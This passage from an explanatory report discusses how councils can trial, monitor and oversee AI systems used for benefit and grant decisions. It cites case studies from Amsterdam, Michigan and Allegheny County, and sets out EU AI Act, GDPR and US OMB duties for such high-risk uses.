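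Neither approach can correct a wrong definition of need. If the past examples count a household as needy only when its actual bills are high, families who keep their bills low by going without heat count as not needy. The program could then report perfect equal opportunity while missing those families in both groups.

### Releasing the system in stages

A staged release lets the council find such problems before many people depend on the system. It starts with a replay, in which the model decides last winter's applications and officials compare its decisions with the original ones. A replay costs the council little and harms nobody, but the original decisions aren't a reliable standard because some may have been wrong. The council also rarely knows how refused families coped, so it usually can't tell whether a grant would have helped them.

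Next, the model can assess new applications alongside officials, without its answers affecting anyone. Officials should decide before they see the model's answer, since otherwise their agreement proves little. Someone else can then review the cases where the model and the officials disagree. This stage shows how the model handles current cases and missing documents, but not how applicants would react to its decisions.

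The third step is a limited trial with real effects. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) describes a test on about 23,000 women, run before the charity ARMMAN used a program to choose which mothers to call. One group received calls chosen by the program, another received calls in a fixed rotation, and a third received no extra calls. Only the calls chosen by the program made a significant difference to engagement. The charity needed the rotation group to know whether the program's choices mattered or any extra calls would have worked as well.

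Amsterdam's trial shows that correcting a model's bias on past cases doesn't guarantee fairness on new ones. The city built a conventional model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for investigation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), the first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, and the developers reduced this bias by reweighting the training data. In a small live pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

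Even a trial without any mistakes leaves some doubt about the error rate. If a model wrongly refuses 1% of eligible families, the chance of seeing no wrongful refusals among 300 eligible families is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A trial of 300 with no wrongful refusals therefore makes an error rate above 1% unlikely, but a 1% rate would still mean 200 wrongful refusals among 20,000 eligible families.

After the trial, the council needs to keep monitoring the system, because prices, applicants and the model can change. For each decision, it should store the application, the prompt, the model version and the result. If an appeal shows that the model misread "lives alone", staff can then find the other affected cases and decide them again without waiting for each family to complain. The council should also keep the old procedure ready for use. Correcting a decision can't undo all the harm, since a family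 wrongly refused in January may go without heating that winter even if it is paid in May. A careful council might therefore let the model approve grants by itself but send every refusal to an official.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

That arrangement works only if the official notices when the model is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, so they didn't depend on the score alone.

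Michigan's experience was much worse. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system to identify fraudulent claims. A review the agency completed in 2017 found that about 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong. Where staff had been involved, 44% of the 22,589 findings, or nearly 10,000, were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between these rates doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped.

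*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person, but the civil servants didn't show this pattern. A human reviewer may therefore correct some of a model's mistakes and let through the ones they already find plausible.

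None of these cases involved a language model. A language model can also give a fluent reason for a wrong answer. Reviewers need the original documents, enough time to read them and the power to overrule the result. In the humanities grants case, the acting chair spotted bad reasons but deferred to DOGE. A council can test its reviewers by adding cases with known mistakes to their queue. If they catch 12 of 20, it shouldn't count on review to stop most errors.

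### Duties in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits and services is a high-risk use of AI. According to Recital 58, this is because people who claim such benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of high-risk systems, including one that ranks applicants for social housing and one that recommends a decision on unemployment benefit to a case handler. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application is also high-risk if its answers influence the decision. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines make clear that human involvement doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category. The guidelines, which the Commission released in May 2026, are not binding. The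 European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Some of the exceptions are risky in practice. A tool that only summarises medical reports for a case handler is exempt if the case handler reviews the relevant information in them. But when GPT-4o summarised benefit rules for the Georgetown researchers, it left out exemptions that could decide a case. A case handler without enough time to check the reports would miss such an omission.

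The category also covers only some uses of these models. A model that sets one subsidy weight for a whole community doesn't evaluate any individual's eligibility, so it may fall outside the category even though it affects everyone's bill. The Commission also excludes systems that assess companies' claims for reimbursement, which suggests that a system assessing a museum's grant wouldn't count either.

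The main duties for these uses don't apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already in use by the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and those authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Councils will have to work out whether a supplier's new model version counts as a significant change.

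One of the delayed duties is the fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page mentions social services and housing as examples, so a charity that manages a housing list may have to do one too. As the European Commission's *Article 27* page set out the duty in May 2026, the organisation must describe the following before it first uses the system:

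- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The organisation must send the results to the national authority that supervises AI systems and update the assessment when something changes. It can build on the impact assessment that data protection law may already require. The list does not require the organisation to state which meaning of "equity" the system applies, so a council could complete every part without noticing that nobody had chosen one. The council should add the definition to its description of the process.

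The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. Checking whether a system treats ethnic groups equally requires data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The new Article 4a allows organisations that build or use AI systems to process such data, as an exception, to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must also protect the ethnicity data, keep them from other parties and delete them once the bias is corrected. Comparing rural with urban households doesn't usually require these steps, because data on where someone lives aren't specially protected.

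Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need the last of these. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a housing office that nearly always follows a model's ranking, even if an official signs each letter. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article while keeping the three exceptions, so an office should check the current text before relying on one.

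### Duties in the United States

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects. AI used for decisions on federal benefits, loans and access to public housing is presumed to be high-impact, with or without human oversight. Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace these rules to an earlier Biden administration memorandum and a decade of advocacy before it, which means that much of the approach has survived a change of administration.

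Before an agency uses such a system, it must test it under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment must compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process, and someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. An agency that can't inspect a commercial model must test it another way, such as by sending it queries and studying the answers. During use, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. The humanities grants ended in the month the memorandum came out, before agencies had to comply.

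Small pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. Where possible, the agency should still follow the practices in these pilots and let people opt in or out. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

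How much protection this gives depends on the agency. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive in effect since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on particular uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that waivers have no independent review or expiry date. The department also removed or edited earlier language about promoting equity, so its staff have less written guidance on that goal than before.

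The definition of "high-impact" is also open to interpretation. The government's personnel office concluded in August that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency might similarly argue that a model that ranks benefit claims only supports its staff. The Commission's examples would make that argument difficult in the EU.

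Contracts for language models have separate rules. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Under the updated policies, contracts must commit suppliers to the administration's principles, and staff must be able to report outputs that violate those principles. These rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them. Both memoranda apply to federal agencies, so a city or charity has to check state law and its funders' conditions.

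### Is a flawed model better than the present system?

Even if a council follows all these rules, its model may still make mistakes. The case for using it anyway is that the present system makes mistakes too. St. Louis's official vulnerability score was a poor guide to which families got housing help, and homelessness experts from the same city often disagreed. Slow decisions also do harm, so a model that cut the wait for a heating grant from eight weeks to one might help more families than it hurt, even if it made a few more mistakes.

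One model can repeat the same mistake everywhere. In an invented example, 500 officials each handle 40 families, and each official has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. About 25 officials will get it wrong, affecting about 1,000 of the 20,000 families, and the number will rarely be far from that. If one model with a 4% chance of misreading the rule handles every family instead, the average falls to 800 families, but there is a 4% chance that all 20,000 are affected and a 96% chance that none are. A family that gets a wrong answer from one official can ask another, but that doesn't help if both use the same model.

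A shared mistake is easier to fix because one test case can reveal it and one change can correct it for everyone, but someone has to check for it. Michigan's system produced false fraud findings for almost two years.

Human inconsistency is a reason to use a particular model only if that model is shown to be more consistent. The two small models in St. Louis produced unstable housing lists, so using them would have replaced one inconsistent system with another. Before release, the council can run the model alongside officials to compare them on its own cases. After release, it can leave a random tenth of applications with officials who don't see the model's answers. If the model starts refusing many more large families than the officials do, the council will have a reason to investigate before the winter is over.
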